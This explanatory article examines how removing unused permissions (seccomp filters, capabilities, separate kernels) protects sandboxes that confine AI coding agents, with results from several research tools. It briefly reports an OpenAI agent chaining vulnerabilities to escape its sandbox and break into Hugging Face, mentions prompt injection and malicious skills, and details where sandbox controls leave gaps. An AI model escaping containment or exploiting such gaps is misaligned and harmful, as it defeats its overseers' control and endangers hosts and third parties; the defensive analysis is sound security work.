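# How well removing unused capabilities protects against attacks in AI agent sandboxes

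## How a sandbox limits what an agent's code can do

An AI coding agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop until it reaches a user's goal. The tools edit files, install packages, run tests and execute whatever commands the model writes. Since people review few of those commands in advance, security engineers recommend running them inside a sandbox. A sandbox limits which files the commands can touch, which machines they can contact and which requests they can make of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The operating system, or a layer beneath it, imposes these limits.

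A permission is anything a sandbox lets code do. Capability minimization means removing every permission the task does not need, which could help in two ways. Hostile code can read fewer files and contact fewer machines. It can also reach less of the host's software, any piece of which may have a bug that lets the code escape. Security engineers call the software that code can reach the attack surface. An escape occurs when code gains access to something outside the sandbox that the policy should have denied.

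The word "capability" has several meanings. To AI researchers it means a skill, such as writing working code. To Linux programmers it means one of the named privileges into which the kernel divides the administrator's power. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined it as an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may access an object. In "capability minimization" it means a permission of any kind. Removing permissions does not make the model less skilled. A model that can write an exploit can still write it in the most restricted sandbox, though there may be nothing for the exploit to act on.

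### Who the attacker is

An attacker normally has to break into a web server before the sandbox around it matters, but an agent's job is to run unreviewed code, so no break-in is needed. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a design for confining agents on Linux developer machines, starts from that assumption. Wang and Zheng note that a single task may install packages, run tests and execute generated Python dozens of times a minute. An attacker may have influenced any of this code, which runs next to the developer's source code and login keys.

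Hostile instructions can reach an agent in several ways. A package can carry a malicious script that the agent runs while installing it. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the model follows them as though the user had written them. Add-on "skills" can combine both methods, since a skill is a written procedure that may bundle its own programs. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that the scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. They argue that the model should be treated like a user in classic operating system security, as an untrusted party whose actions something else must check.

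The model can also go wrong with no attacker present. In *SideKernel*, a sandbox design for Apple computers, Prasakis (2026) lists dangerous hallucinations as one cause and cites the OpenAI agent system that chained several vulnerabilities to leave its sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Prasakis argues that, whatever the cause, designers should assume an adversary fully controls everything inside the sandbox. They then have to defend its boundaries with the host, where hostile code could install malware or delete files, and with the network, through which it could leak data or attack other people's machines.

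These two designs treat the kernel differently. Wang and Zheng trust the host's kernel and put vulnerabilities in it out of scope. Prasakis gives the agent its own kernel to keep it from reaching the host's. So a sandbox can work as its makers promised and still be compromised through a kernel bug, and much of capability minimization exists to reduce that risk.

### One command on its way to the kernel

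Suppose an agent has changed some code and will now run the project's tests. The model outputs the command as text. The agent program parses the text and has the operating system start a new process. The sandbox must apply its limits to that process before any test code runs. Sandlock, for instance, pauses the new process until its supervisor, a separate program that will monitor the process, has attached to it.

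Some of the limits restrict what the process can see. Linux namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the file tree, the process list, the network interfaces and the user accounts, so a test that lists running programs finds only the ones in its own group. A container is such a group, usually with further restrictions, and it shares the host's kernel. Namespaces do not cover the kernel keyring, which stores credentials, so container software has to protect it by other means.

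A sandbox can also take away administrator powers. A Unix process traditionally ran either as root, the administrator account, and skipped every permission check in the kernel, or as an ordinary user and was subject to all of them. Linux has since split root's power into pieces called capabilities, and Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* lists 41 of them. One lets a process set the system clock; another lets it reboot the machine. Some are much broader than others. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers dozens of loosely related operations, from mounting file systems to administering device drivers, and *capabilities(7)* says it "can plausibly be called 'the new root'". An ordinary test suite should need none of the 41. Once a process drops a capability, it can regain it only by running a program file that confers it, and a setting named no_new_privs prevents that too.

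The tests start once these limits are in place. They can compute freely in their own memory, but to open a file, start another program or send a packet they must make a system call, a request to the kernel. Kerrisk (2019), in *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface*, counts about 400 system calls and describes each as a possible line of attack. Most programs use a small subset. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, many calls go unused for a process's entire lifetime.

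A seccomp filter is a short program that the kernel runs at every system call, before carrying out the call. The filter receives the call's number, up to six argument values and a code for the processor architecture. It can allow the call, make it fail with an error, kill the process or pass the decision to a supervisor. It can also treat different uses of the same call differently. For example, one of Kerrisk's demonstration filters checks the flags on a request to open a file. It lets the program open an existing file for reading, returns an error if the program tries to open one for writing, and kills the program if it tries to create one.

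No process can remove a filter once it is in place, and child processes inherit it. If the test suite starts a shell and the shell starts a compiler, the compiler runs under the same rules. Filtering slows programs only slightly. Kerrisk timed one of the fastest system calls under a six-instruction filter and found that it took 15% longer, or 75% longer with the kernel's filter compiler switched off. Calls that do more work would slow down by a smaller percentage.

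A major limitation of a seccomp filter is that it cannot check which file a program opens. When a test opens a file, it passes the memory address of the file's name, and the filter cannot read what is stored at that address. The filter can therefore block writing while allowing reading, but it cannot let the test read a fixture while blocking access to a private key. This restriction is deliberate, because another thread could change the name after the filter checked it and before the kernel used it. The Linux kernel documentation states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes the filter as a tool for people who build sandboxes.

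The kernel decides access to particular files in later checks. It looks up the path in the process's own view of the file tree and applies the ordinary permissions that file owners set. If those allow the access, the kernel then applies mandatory access control (MAC), using rules that the administrator sets and the confined program cannot change. The two common MAC systems on Linux are SELinux and AppArmor. SELinux policy permits only interactions that a rule explicitly grants, according to Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux*, and a process that breaks the policy gets an error, according to Red Hat's *SELinux Architecture*. Sandlock relies on Landlock, a kernel mechanism that similarly restricts access to file paths and some network ports but doesn't need administrator rights to set up.

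Suppose one of the tests downloads sample data. The seccomp filter can check what kind of socket the process requests, but not the destination, which is again in memory the filter can't read. Network rules therefore need other mechanisms. A sandbox can give the process a network namespace with no route out, or a firewall can check the packets. Sandlock uses a third method when a rule names a host. The kernel pauses the call while the supervisor reads the destination once, checks its own copy against a list, and then makes the connection on the process's behalf. For rules about particular web pages, Sandlock routes the traffic through a local proxy. This works on encrypted traffic only if the confined program accepts the sandbox's own certificate; otherwise the rules can restrict only where a connection goes.

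### Least privilege, and Docker's version of it

All of these controls follow the principle of least privilege, which computer scientists have stated since the 1970s. It holds that every program should run with only the privileges it needs to finish its job. The privileges an agent needs keep changing. Wang and Zheng point out that installing a package requires network access and permission to write to the project's dependency folder, and that the test run that follows should keep neither. A policy fixed at the start has to cover both steps, so it leaves the tests with excess grants, meaning permissions that the current task does not need.

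A policy can be an allowlist, which permits only the actions it lists, or a blocklist, which permits everything else. They differ most in how mistakes show up. If an allowlist omits something a legitimate program needs, the program breaks and somebody complains. A gap in a blocklist breaks nothing, so it can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. An allowlist also blocks system calls introduced after it was written.

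Docker, one of the most widely used tools for running containers, applies an allowlist of system calls by default. The exact number of blocked calls is unclear, but the default profile appears to block several dozen and leave roughly 250 or more open. The current documentation says it blocks "around 44 system calls out of 300+", yet a table further down the same page, which covers only the significant blocked calls, has 55 rows. Some of those calls are blocked only in certain cases. The call that creates processes fails only when it would also create new namespaces, and one debugging call fails only on kernels older than version 4.8. At least one row is out of date. The total also rises whenever the kernel gains a call that nobody adds to the allowlist.

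The count also overstates what the filter does alone. According to the table's notes, 35 of the 55 rows concern calls that a missing Linux capability would also stop, and several of the remaining 20 are obsolete. The filter adds protection of its own in a few places. It blocks io_uring, a fast input and output interface, because attackers can use flaws in it to break out of containers. It also blocks the keyring and stops code from creating a new user namespace, which Linux allows without any capability. The overlap is still useful. In June 2026 Docker's *release notes* (2026) reported a flaw that let a crafted build request switch off both seccomp and AppArmor for a build container, while the limits on Linux capabilities stayed in force.

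Docker describes the default profile as "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility", and a flaw disclosed in 2026 showed the risk of that compromise. On April 29 researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in the kernel's cryptographic interface that dates back to about 2017. Code in a default container could reach it because the profile allowed the type of socket involved. Docker made two attempts at a fix (Docker, 2026). The May 1 release tightened the seccomp filter but also cut off networking for many 32-bit programs. The May 6 release lifted the part of the block that caused this (the outdated row in the table) and added MAC rules to cover the gap. In November Docker also blocked a set of obsolete socket families. Containers that had no use for these interfaces had been able to reach them for years because the default has to work for all users.

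### What the sandbox still shares with the host

In a container, every system call that the filter allows runs in the host's kernel, so the code inside is, in the gVisor project's words, "one system call away from host compromise". gVisor is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that acts as the kernel for the code it confines. If a test requests its process number, gVisor answers from its own table without calling the host's kernel. When gVisor needs the host, it makes its own system call, under a strict seccomp filter, and never forwards the original. An attacker would have to exploit one bug in gVisor and another in the host's kernel. A virtual machine runs a complete second kernel on simulated hardware, and the code inside can get out only through the hypervisor, the host software that runs the machine. Because a second kernel takes time to boot and needs memory reserved for it, the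 virtual machines in agent sandboxes are often microVMs, which have a stripped-down kernel. Prasakis notes that Amazon runs customers' code this way in its Lambda service.

Both of these separate-kernel sandboxes greatly shrink the attack surface but don't eliminate it. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that a virtual machine's simulated devices can be more complex than a simple system call, and that bugs in them carry the same risks. (The gVisor project is comparing a rival with its own product there, but it also acknowledges that a read inside gVisor can still cause a read on the host.) Neither design reliably stops side-channel attacks, in which code infers secrets from the behavior of a processor it shares with other code. A separate kernel also doesn't restrict permissions that the policy grants on purpose. If the tests may read customer records and reach the internet, hostile code among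 them can send the records out.

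## How to tell which permissions are unused

Researchers have studied how to identify unused permissions most closely for system calls, which come from a fixed list. "Unused" can mean that the program never made the call during recorded runs, that no path through its code leads to the call, or that the task would succeed without the call even if the program makes it.

The three meanings give very different answers. *Loupe* (Lefeuvre, Gain and colleagues, 2023) compared them on Redis, a popular in-memory database. An analysis of the compiled code found 103 system calls that Redis might make. Redis made 68 while running its full test suite, but needed only 42 to pass the suite reliably and 20 to run a standard benchmark. An allowlist for Redis could therefore have as few as 20 entries or as many as 103.

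The Loupe tool ran a program's test suite repeatedly, disabling one system call at a time by either returning a "not implemented" error or reporting success without doing anything. If the tests still passed, Loupe marked the call as unnecessary. A final run checked that the tests also passed with all the unnecessary calls disabled together. Across seven popular server programs and databases, an average of 46% of the calls recorded during test suites were unnecessary in this sense.

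The 42 calls would still make a risky allowlist. Lefeuvre and colleagues wanted to help developers of new operating systems decide what to build first. Also, a test suite can pass even when an important call has failed. If that call was supposed to save data to disk or give up a privilege, the program could keep running without a protection its developers relied on.

### From a compiled program to an allowlist

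Several tools generate security filters using static analysis, which examines a program without running it. They base the filter on what the code can reach, which tends to allow too much. *sysfilter* (DeMarinis, Williams-King et al., 2020) applies this approach to ordinary Linux programs without needing their source code.

Most programs make few system calls directly. They call functions in shared libraries, mainly the standard C library, and those functions make the system calls. So sysfilter starts by collecting the libraries a program uses. It reads the list of libraries in the program's executable file, then the list in each of those libraries, and continues until it finds no new ones. Plugins that a program loads while running may not appear in these lists, and the user has to supply any that are missing.

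Next, sysfilter builds a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. It starts with the functions that run automatically when the program starts and ends, then follows every direct call from there. Reading the machine code correctly requires the boundaries of each function, which sysfilter gets from data that compilers embed for handling errors.

Indirect calls are harder to trace because the program calls whatever function an address stored in memory points to, and it is very difficult to work out in advance which function that will be. So sysfilter treats every function whose address the program stores anywhere as a possible target. This includes a lot of code that never runs. To reduce it, sysfilter discards functions whose addresses appear only in code that the program cannot reach.

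DeMarinis and colleagues illustrate this with a toy program of eleven functions. Four of them are reached through automatic startup or direct calls. Adding every function with a stored address, and everything those functions call, raises the total to ten. The trimming step removes two, leaving eight. If the file still contains its symbol table, which lists the names and sizes of the program's functions and data, sysfilter can remove three more, leaving the five functions that can run. Without the table, any system calls in those three functions would stay on the allowlist unnecessarily.

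Once the graph is finished, sysfilter extracts the system call numbers. A program puts the call's number in a specific processor register before handing control to the kernel. In each reachable function, sysfilter finds the instruction that makes a system call and works backward to the one that set the register. That instruction usually contains the number as a constant. If the number comes from memory instead, sysfilter stops or warns that its list may be incomplete.

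Finally, it turns the list into a seccomp filter and attaches it through a small library that loads with the program. The filter kills the process if it makes a system call not on the list. It also rejects calls in another architecture's format, since the same call number can mean a different call there. It does not check argument values.

DeMarinis and colleagues ran this analysis on the C and C++ programs in Debian, a Linux distribution. It succeeded on 30,398 of 33,829 program files (about 90%). The kernel at the time offered 347 system calls. The median program could reach 90 of them, the 90th percentile was 145, and the maximum was 215. Even the command "false", which only reports failure, could reach 40, because the code that loads its libraries needs them. About 45% of the programs did not need execve, the call that runs another program, and about 65% did not need the call that lets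 a program listen for network connections.

Nine in ten programs could run without at least 202 of the 347 system calls. Docker's default profile blocks only several dozen, so a profile for a single known program could block many more.

### Whether the program still runs

People will soon turn off a filter that breaks their program. DeMarinis and colleagues generated filters for 411 program files and ran about 38,500 tests from the projects' own test suites, and the filtered programs passed them all. About four-fifths of those tests were for one database, SQLite, so the evidence is narrower than the total suggests. The researchers also left out tests that ran arbitrary external programs, such as Vim scripts containing any command and the Perl scripts in the suite for Nginx, a web server. That exclusion makes sense for a tool that confines one known program, but less so for a coding agent,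 which mostly runs arbitrary programs.

Thévenon, Nguetchouang and colleagues (2024), in *B-Side*, later recorded the calls that six programs made during their full test suites and found that sysfilter's lists omitted some of them. They attribute the omissions mostly to wrappers, which are functions that receive a call number from elsewhere in the program. A search that stays inside one function can't find where such a number came from. It is unclear why the earlier tests, which covered three of the same six programs, showed no failures.

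B-Side can follow a number from one function to another, and it missed none of the recorded calls. Its lists were also shorter, averaging 55 calls for Debian programs that use shared libraries, compared with 96 for sysfilter. The averages cover different programs, since B-Side finished on 214 of the 326 and sysfilter on 108, but they suggest that many of the calls on sysfilter's lists are excess grants. Thévenon and colleagues don't promise that B-Side's lists are complete, and they say no existing tool for compiled programs can guarantee this.

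Dynamic tracing is a simpler method, which involves running the program under a typical workload, recording its calls and allowing only those. Rostamipoor, Ghavamnia and Polychronakis (2023), in *Confine*, describe how this can fail with Nginx. When its cache fills up, Nginx deletes old files with a call that it normally uses for nothing else. A trace would include that call only if the testers had requested enough files to fill the cache. Another call appears only when somebody asks for a directory listing, and two more only when an administrator upgrades Nginx without dropping its connections. A filter built from an ordinary trace could therefore pass every test and still break the server weeks later, when the cache fills.

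Tracing tends to miss calls that the program needs only occasionally, while static analysis tends to include calls it never makes. Thévenon and colleagues consider the omissions unacceptable in production, whereas the extra calls only make the filter looser. Their preference for static analysis seems reasonable if the program is known in advance, because I/O errors, full disks and other rare conditions are hard to reproduce during tracing.

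### Containers, and what a server needs after startup

A container usually runs more than one program. A database container, for instance, might start with a script that creates folders and sets file ownership before it launches the database. The Confine tool handles this by combining recording with static analysis. It starts the container, records which programs run in the first 30 seconds, and then analyzes each program's code to determine its system calls. If the container runs a new program after that, the user has to add it by hand.

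Rostamipoor and colleagues tested Confine on 27 images from Docker Hub, a public library of containers. The filters disabled more than 145 of 335 system calls on average, and the number ranged from 114 for the database Postgres to 176 for the Apache web server. The researchers checked that each container kept running and that its logs matched those of an unfiltered copy, which is a weaker check than running a full test suite.

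Many of the calls still allowed were there for the setup scripts. Confine therefore installs a second, stricter filter just before the main program starts, which increased the number of disabled calls by 25% on average. The number rose from 159 to 204 for Nginx and from 114 to 186 for Postgres, whose setup runs many small utilities.

Confine also restricts the arguments of the system calls that containers need. If the code always passes the same constants to a call, the filter can reject all other values. For example, the call that creates processes accepts 53 flags and signals, but the 27 containers used only three combinations of them.

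The same idea works within a single program. Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues (2020) observed in *Temporal System Call Specialization for Attack Surface Reduction* that a server does many things only while starting. It reads its configuration, opens its network ports and creates worker processes, then settles into a loop of answering requests. Their method requires the source code and an expert who marks the function where the loop begins. It works out which system calls the server can still reach from there and blocks the rest at that point. The block is permanent, so an attacker who later takes over the server can't get those calls back.

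The reductions varied across six servers. Bind, which translates internet names into addresses, went from 127 system calls over its lifetime to 85 while serving requests. Nginx went only from 104 to 97. The count understates the benefit because the calls that Nginx and Apache lost included execve. Losing it makes it much harder for an attacker who has taken over a web server to start other programs, which attackers often want to do.

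Later tools need less help from experts. Rajagopalan, Kleftogiorgos and colleagues (2023) built SysPart, which identifies the serving phase from a server's compiled code. B-Side can also divide a program into phases, but this gained little for Nginx. Thévenon and colleagues found 15 phases, but Nginx still needed 79 to 83 of its 93 calls in the ones where it would spend nearly all its time. *C2C* (Ghavamnia, Palit and Polychronakis, 2022) instead uses the administrator's settings to block calls that only switched-off features would need. This comes closer to identifying what the task requires, since the settings describe what somebody wants the program to do.

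### An agent has no fixed program

All of these tools assume that somebody has already chosen the program and that its developers meant well. They address the danger that an attacker might hijack it later. Under those assumptions, the program's own code is a good guide to what it should be allowed to do.

A coding agent with a shell, a compiler and a package installer decides which programs to run as it works. Wang and Zheng describe its behavior as "generated, not known in advance". Anyone who writes the allowlist beforehand has to cover every program the agent might reasonably choose. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) attributes this difficulty to the language model, which "represents all possible programs at once".

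Inheritance makes this worse because a child process keeps its parent's filter, so a program can't work properly if the filter on the shell that started it blocks a system call it needs. DeMarinis and colleagues describe a program that needs 4 calls and starts another that needs 16. To make both work, sysfilter allows the first program all 18 calls that appear on either list. A stricter mode cuts the list to 16 just before the second program starts, but the first still has to begin with 18. A shell has the same problem, but it could start thousands of different programs. sysfilter also has to know which programs those are, and it could identify the target of only about 30% of the execve calls in the Debian survey.

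The sysfilter tests roughly indicate how long an agent's allowlist would have to be. The table shows results for some of the software DeMarinis and colleagues tested. If a package contains several programs, the count covers them all.

| Software | Program files | System calls needed |
|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg (audio and video) | 124 | 167 |
| Vim (text editor) | 3 | 163 |
| MariaDB (database) | 156 | 153 |
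| GNU Coreutils (basic file and text commands) | 100 | 148 |
| SQLite (database) | 7 | 139 |
| Wget (downloads) | 1 | 107 |

These lists overlap, so adding their counts overstates how many system calls an agent needs. The sum for FFmpeg, Vim and MariaDB is 483, which is more calls than the kernel has. An agent that may run all three needs at least the 167 calls on FFmpeg's list, the longest of the three. It probably needs more, since FFmpeg's list is unlikely to include every call that a text editor and a database need. An agent that never handles video or databases would still need the basic file commands, and therefore at least 148 calls, which is above the 90th percentile for a single Debian program.

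The system calls used across a whole Linux distribution give a rough upper estimate of what an agent might need. Tsai, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *A Study of Modern Linux API Usage and Compatibility*, analyzed all the applications in Ubuntu 15.04, and Lefeuvre and colleagues give the resulting total as 272 system calls. An agent that can install any package could in principle need all of them, though some belong to administrative programs that a coding task doesn't need. Actual use is lower. Lefeuvre and colleagues traced 116 applications under various workloads and recorded 180 different calls in total.

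These figures come from different years and methods, so they aren't conclusive, but they suggest that a general-purpose agent's allowlist would be two or three times as long as the median program's. At the upper end of that range, it would be about as permissive as Docker's default.

Confine's results support the same conclusion. When Rostamipoor and colleagues counted every program in an image, instead of only those that ran, the filter could block fewer than 80 system calls. They also excluded images that only launch a shell or that serve as a base for other software. Those images most resemble an agent's sandbox, so Confine would probably disable fewer calls there than its average of 145.

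An agent with a compiler or a Python interpreter can write new programs, whereas a shell only chooses among existing ones. Thévenon and colleagues leave interpreters out of B-Side's scope, and DeMarinis and colleagues say that sysfilter isn't suited to programs that run arbitrary scripts. Confine accepts interpreters, but it allows every system call the interpreter could make for any script. It also restricted fewer arguments for the Perl container than for any other, because some of the values depend on the script. Rostamipoor and colleagues point to Saphire, which analyzes the PHP interpreter to produce narrower lists of allowed calls for PHP programs, but this analysis has to be done separately for each language.

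Having the sandbox analyze each new program after the agent writes it and before it runs would be too slow for an agent that runs dozens of commands a minute. The median analysis in the Debian survey took about 30 seconds. Faster tools might solve that. The more serious problem is that static analysis lists all the calls the code can reach, whether or not the code should make them. If an attacker wrote the program, the allowlist will include the calls that the attack needs.

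Traces of earlier sessions are of limited help in finding unused permissions. A trace of Nginx misses its rare code paths, and a trace of an agent misses those as well as every program the agent hasn't yet had a reason to run. If one of the sessions included hostile code, a permission list built from the trace would also allow what that code did.

Even without knowing which programs an agent will run, a designer can remove system calls that no ordinary coding task should need, such as those that load kernel modules or reboot the machine. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock takes a similar approach, blocking a conservative set of calls and allowing most others. Its rules about files and network destinations can be much more specific to the task, and some can change during a run. Restricting writes to the project's folder is useful whichever program does the writing.

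Deriving such rules automatically is harder than counting system calls because the relevant files and hosts depend on the task rather than coming from a fixed list. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a shift from granting permissions once at the start toward narrowing them at each step. A narrow grant would cover which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs one, which file or recipient it may act on, and how much data comes back. PAuth, one of the systems it discusses, derives permissions from the user's plain-language request. But requests can be ambiguous, and an attacker who manipulates the prompt may cause PAuth to grant permissions the user didn't intend.

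## How to measure what a filter removes

Most of the tools described so far come with a count of the system calls they block, as Rostamipoor and colleagues give for Confine. Blocking more calls lowers the risk of escape only if three claims hold:

1. The kernel code that a task never uses contains flaws an attacker could exploit.
2. Blocking the calls the task doesn't need makes that code unreachable.
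3. The attacker can't reach the same goal through the calls that remain.

All three are partly true, and each faces a serious objection.

### From fewer permissions to less risk

In *Lock-in-Pop*, Li, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues (2017) provide evidence that many flaws are in unused code. They compared the kernel code that popular applications run every day with code that they rarely use, and found significantly fewer security bugs in the popular code. To identify the popular code, they ran the top 50 packages from Ubuntu's popularity contest, according to NYU Secure Systems Lab's *Make Popular Paths Popular* (2018).

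Popular code has flaws too. *SecQuant* (Jang, Song and colleagues, 2022) notes that exploits for Dirty COW, a well-known Linux flaw from 2016, relied on the calls write and madvise. Almost every program needs write, which outputs data, and madvise only gives the kernel hints about memory use, so a filter that blocks unused calls would probably leave both available. The argument for filtering still holds as long as a fair share of flaws are in unused code, which is what Li and colleagues found.

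The finding is about paths through the kernel, though, and one system call can lead to many paths. The socket call, for example, opens ordinary internet connections, but it also gave access to the obsolete socket families that Docker later blocked. A filter that allows socket without checking its arguments leaves the rarely used paths behind that call open. The finding therefore supports checking arguments as well as blocking whole calls.

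Blocking a system call doesn't always make its code unreachable. Jang and colleagues list more than a dozen groups of calls, each of which shares a function inside the kernel. For example, three different calls can open a file through the same function. If the shared function has a flaw, a filter has to block the whole group to make the flaw unreachable. This is easy if the designer knows about the group and the task needs none of its calls.

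If one container's filter blocks a dangerous call but its neighbor's filter allows it, hostile code in the neighbor can take over the shared kernel and with it every container on the machine. In *Securing Container-based Clouds with Syscall-aware Scheduling*, Le, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) traced 42 popular containers and found that each used between 9% and 37% of the kernel's 335 calls. The overlap between two containers ranged from 23% to 99%. They therefore placed containers with similar needs on the same machines, which in their experiments reduced the number of machines that an attack could affect by up to 46% compared with the default placement in Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers. Someone who runs several agents on one machine has the same problem, and can solve it by filtering all of them strictly or giving each its own kernel.

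Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, examined the default settings of five products for running AI-written code. Two of them, microsandbox and Daytona, had no seccomp filter on any thread of the process they checked. Daytona starts its containers in privileged mode, which turns off Docker's default filter. The missing filter matters more for Daytona because its containers share the host's kernel, while microsandbox runs code in a microVM.

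The claim that attackers can't find a substitute is the weakest of the three. Hassan, Tahir and colleagues, in *Evaluating Container Debloaters* (2023), point out that some system calls overlap. For example, several return the status of a file, and several receive messages from a network connection. Blocking one of them has little effect on an attacker who only wants that function. An attacker who wants to exploit a particular kernel flaw has fewer options, since only certain calls lead to it. But the attacker could use another flaw, and this kind of filter can't block a flaw that is reachable through calls the task needs. Filtering still reduces the number of flaws an attacker can use, so an attacker with one exploit may be stuck and one with ten may need to try several.

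### What a count hides

Counting blocked calls treats every call as equally important, so the count can't rank two filters that block different calls. A filter that blocks 150 calls could be safer than one that blocks 200 if it blocks the calls attackers use most and the other doesn't.

Different measures can also rank sandboxes differently. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the filter in e2b, which uses Amazon's Firecracker microVM, allows 55 system calls, while gVisor's allows 84. But when they tested whether code inside each sandbox could reach 14 kernel interfaces associated with past exploits, it could reach 7 from e2b and 5 from gVisor.

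Even the second count is hard to interpret. Arrakis, another microVM product, had 12 reachable interfaces, one more than Daytona. Daytona's interfaces belong to the host's kernel, while code in Arrakis mostly reaches the guest's kernel. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the guest's kernel still has to escape the virtual machine. Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn that an interface can be reachable without being exploitable, and they decline to combine their measurements into an overall score.

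Hassan and colleagues tested how much blocking more calls helps in practice. They compared three debloating tools, which remove parts of a container that its application doesn't need. Confine, described earlier, analyzes the code. Speaker records the calls an application makes while starting and while serving, and blocks the rest in each phase. SlimToolkit combines both methods and also deletes files. They applied the tools to seven applications: MySQL, Redis, MongoDB, Nginx, the Apache web server, Python and Node.js. They then ran 84 functional tests and standard benchmarks.

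Researchers checked which known flaws each filter blocked by searching the kernel's change history for the functions that developers had changed to fix each flaw, then tracing which system calls led to those functions. They counted a flaw as blocked only if the filter stopped all the calls that led there. This accounts for several calls sharing the same code, as long as the map of the kernel used for the tracing is accurate.

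Speaker blocked the most calls and Confine the fewest. The table shows how many calls Confine kept that the other two tools both removed, and how many known flaws those calls led to.

| Application | Extra calls that Confine kept | Known flaws associated with them |
|---|---|---|
| Apache web server | 84 | 3 |
| Redis | 111 | 4 |
| Python | 141 | 6 |

Only 11 of the 141 extra calls for Python were connected to those six flaws. Blocking the other 130 would have made Confine's count look far better without stopping any more known flaws, though it might have stopped some unknown ones.

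Containers processed by Speaker and Confine passed all 84 tests. SlimToolkit shrank the images by 79% on average, but its MySQL container crashed and its Python container failed a quarter of the tests because the tool had deleted files they needed.

Speaker's perfect score is less impressive than it seems, because the researchers wrote both the 50 test cases they trained it on and the separate ones they used to check it. The four functional tests for Nginx covered only command-line options, so they would not reveal the failure described earlier, which happens when the server's cache fills up days later. The Python tests also covered mostly command-line options, and Speaker and SlimToolkit heavily restricted network calls for the two language interpreters. A coding agent could well fail to install a package under such a filter.

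### Which known flaws stay within reach

The share of known flaws that a filter makes unreachable is a better measure than the number of system calls it blocks. DeMarinis and colleagues took 23 publicly known Linux kernel flaws, identified the system calls involved in each, and checked those calls against the allowlists that sysfilter had generated for about 30,000 Debian programs. They didn't run any exploits, but counted a program as able to attack the kernel if its allowlist still contained the affected call.

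The share of programs that could still make the affected call ranged from 0.09% to 64.34% depending on the flaw, with few values in the middle. It was above 55% for ten flaws and below 0.5% for eight others.

Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues (2026), in *SysComb*, did a similar test with 45 kernel flaws and nine server programs, including Nginx, Redis and MySQL. They built the allowlists by recording each server's calls while its test suite ran. For each server, they made one filter for its whole lifetime and a stricter one for when it is answering requests. The table compares some results from both studies.

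| System call | What it does | Debian programs that can still make it | Servers (of 9) protected by one filter | Servers protected while answering requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clone or unshare | Creates processes and namespaces | 64.34% | 3 | 6 |
| write | Outputs data | 64.34% | 0 | 0 |
| socket | Opens a network connection point | 62.93% | 0 | 1 |
| setsockopt | Changes network settings | 57.11% | 1 | 3 |
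| keyctl | Manages the kernel keyring | 9.30% | 9 | 9 |
| ptrace | Inspects and controls another process | 0.42% | 9 | 9 |
| bpf | Loads small programs into the kernel | 0.12% | 9 | 9 |
| adjtimex | Adjusts the system clock | 0.09% | 9 | 9 |

Filtering works well against flaws in specialized calls such as ptrace and bpf, because hardly any program needs them. It does much less about flaws in clone and socket, which ordinary programs use all the time. (The 64% for write seems low. It is unclear how a third of Debian's programs could do without the basic call for output, and none of the nine servers could.)

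Rossi and colleagues say the stricter filters gave better protection against 17 of the 45 flaws, though their table appears to show 18. Across the table's 405 combinations of server and flaw, the single filters blocked 211 (52%) and the stricter ones blocked 250 (62%). Both percentages may be too high, because the test suites covered only 79% of the servers' code on average and the recordings could have missed calls that the servers sometimes need.

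The Debian results also suggest a policy for software that nobody has analyzed. The eight flaws that filtering handles best involve just six calls: ptrace, bpf, adjtimex, pivot_root, io_submit and perf_event_open. At most 376 of the 30,398 programs, about 1.2%, could make any of these calls. A designer could therefore block all six for every program and break very little, although debuggers need ptrace and a coding agent may use a debugger.

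For the other flaws, the percentages overstate how well a filter would protect an agent, because they are based on a separate filter for each program. An agent's sandbox usually has one filter for everything the agent runs. Each of the 23 flaws involves calls that at least 26 Debian programs can make, so a filter that let an agent run every program in Debian would leave all 23 flaws reachable.

### Weighting calls by their use in exploits

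Jang and colleagues tried to weight each system call by how much it matters to attackers. They collected 298 public exploit programs for the Linux kernel and worked out which calls each one makes, mostly through static analysis.

The simplest weight for a call, the number of exploits that use it, would be high for calls like close and exit, which programs of all kinds use for housekeeping. Words like "the" cause a similar problem for search engines, which often use a formula called TF-IDF. It raises a word's weight if the word appears often in one document and lowers it if the word appears in many documents. Jang and colleagues kept the part that lowers the weight, the inverse document frequency (IDF). They replaced the other part with a class frequency (CF), where a class is a group of exploits for the same flaw, because repeating a call within one exploit doesn't make it more important.

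For a system call $s$ and an exploit $e$, the formulas are:

$$\text{idf}(s) = \log_{N}\left(\frac{N}{n_s + 1}\right)$$

$$\text{cf}(s, e) = \frac{\text{severity}_e}{10} \times \frac{c_s}{|C_e| + 1}$$

$$V(s, e) = \text{cf}(s, e) \times \text{idf}(s)$$

Here $N$ is the total number of exploits, and $n_s$ is the number that use the call. The exploit belongs to class $C_e$, which contains $|C_e|$ exploits, $c_s$ of which use the call. Severity is the flaw's score on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10. The final weight of a call is the sum of its values $V$ divided by $n_s$.

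Suppose there are 100 exploits and 9 of them use a certain call. Its idf is the base-100 logarithm of 100/10, which is 0.5. If one of the 9 exploits targets a flaw with severity 8, and all three exploits in its class use the call, then cf is 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6. The value for that exploit is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A call that appears in 99 of the 100 exploits scores 0 however severe the flaws are, because its idf is the logarithm of 100/100, which is 0.

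The weights match the Debian results on which calls are worth blocking. Among the 185 calls in the exploits, ptrace has a weight of 0.169 and bpf 0.142, compared with 0.060 for socket and 0.035 for clone. As a check, Jang and colleagues compared exploits for the same flaw and found nearly identical patterns of weights.

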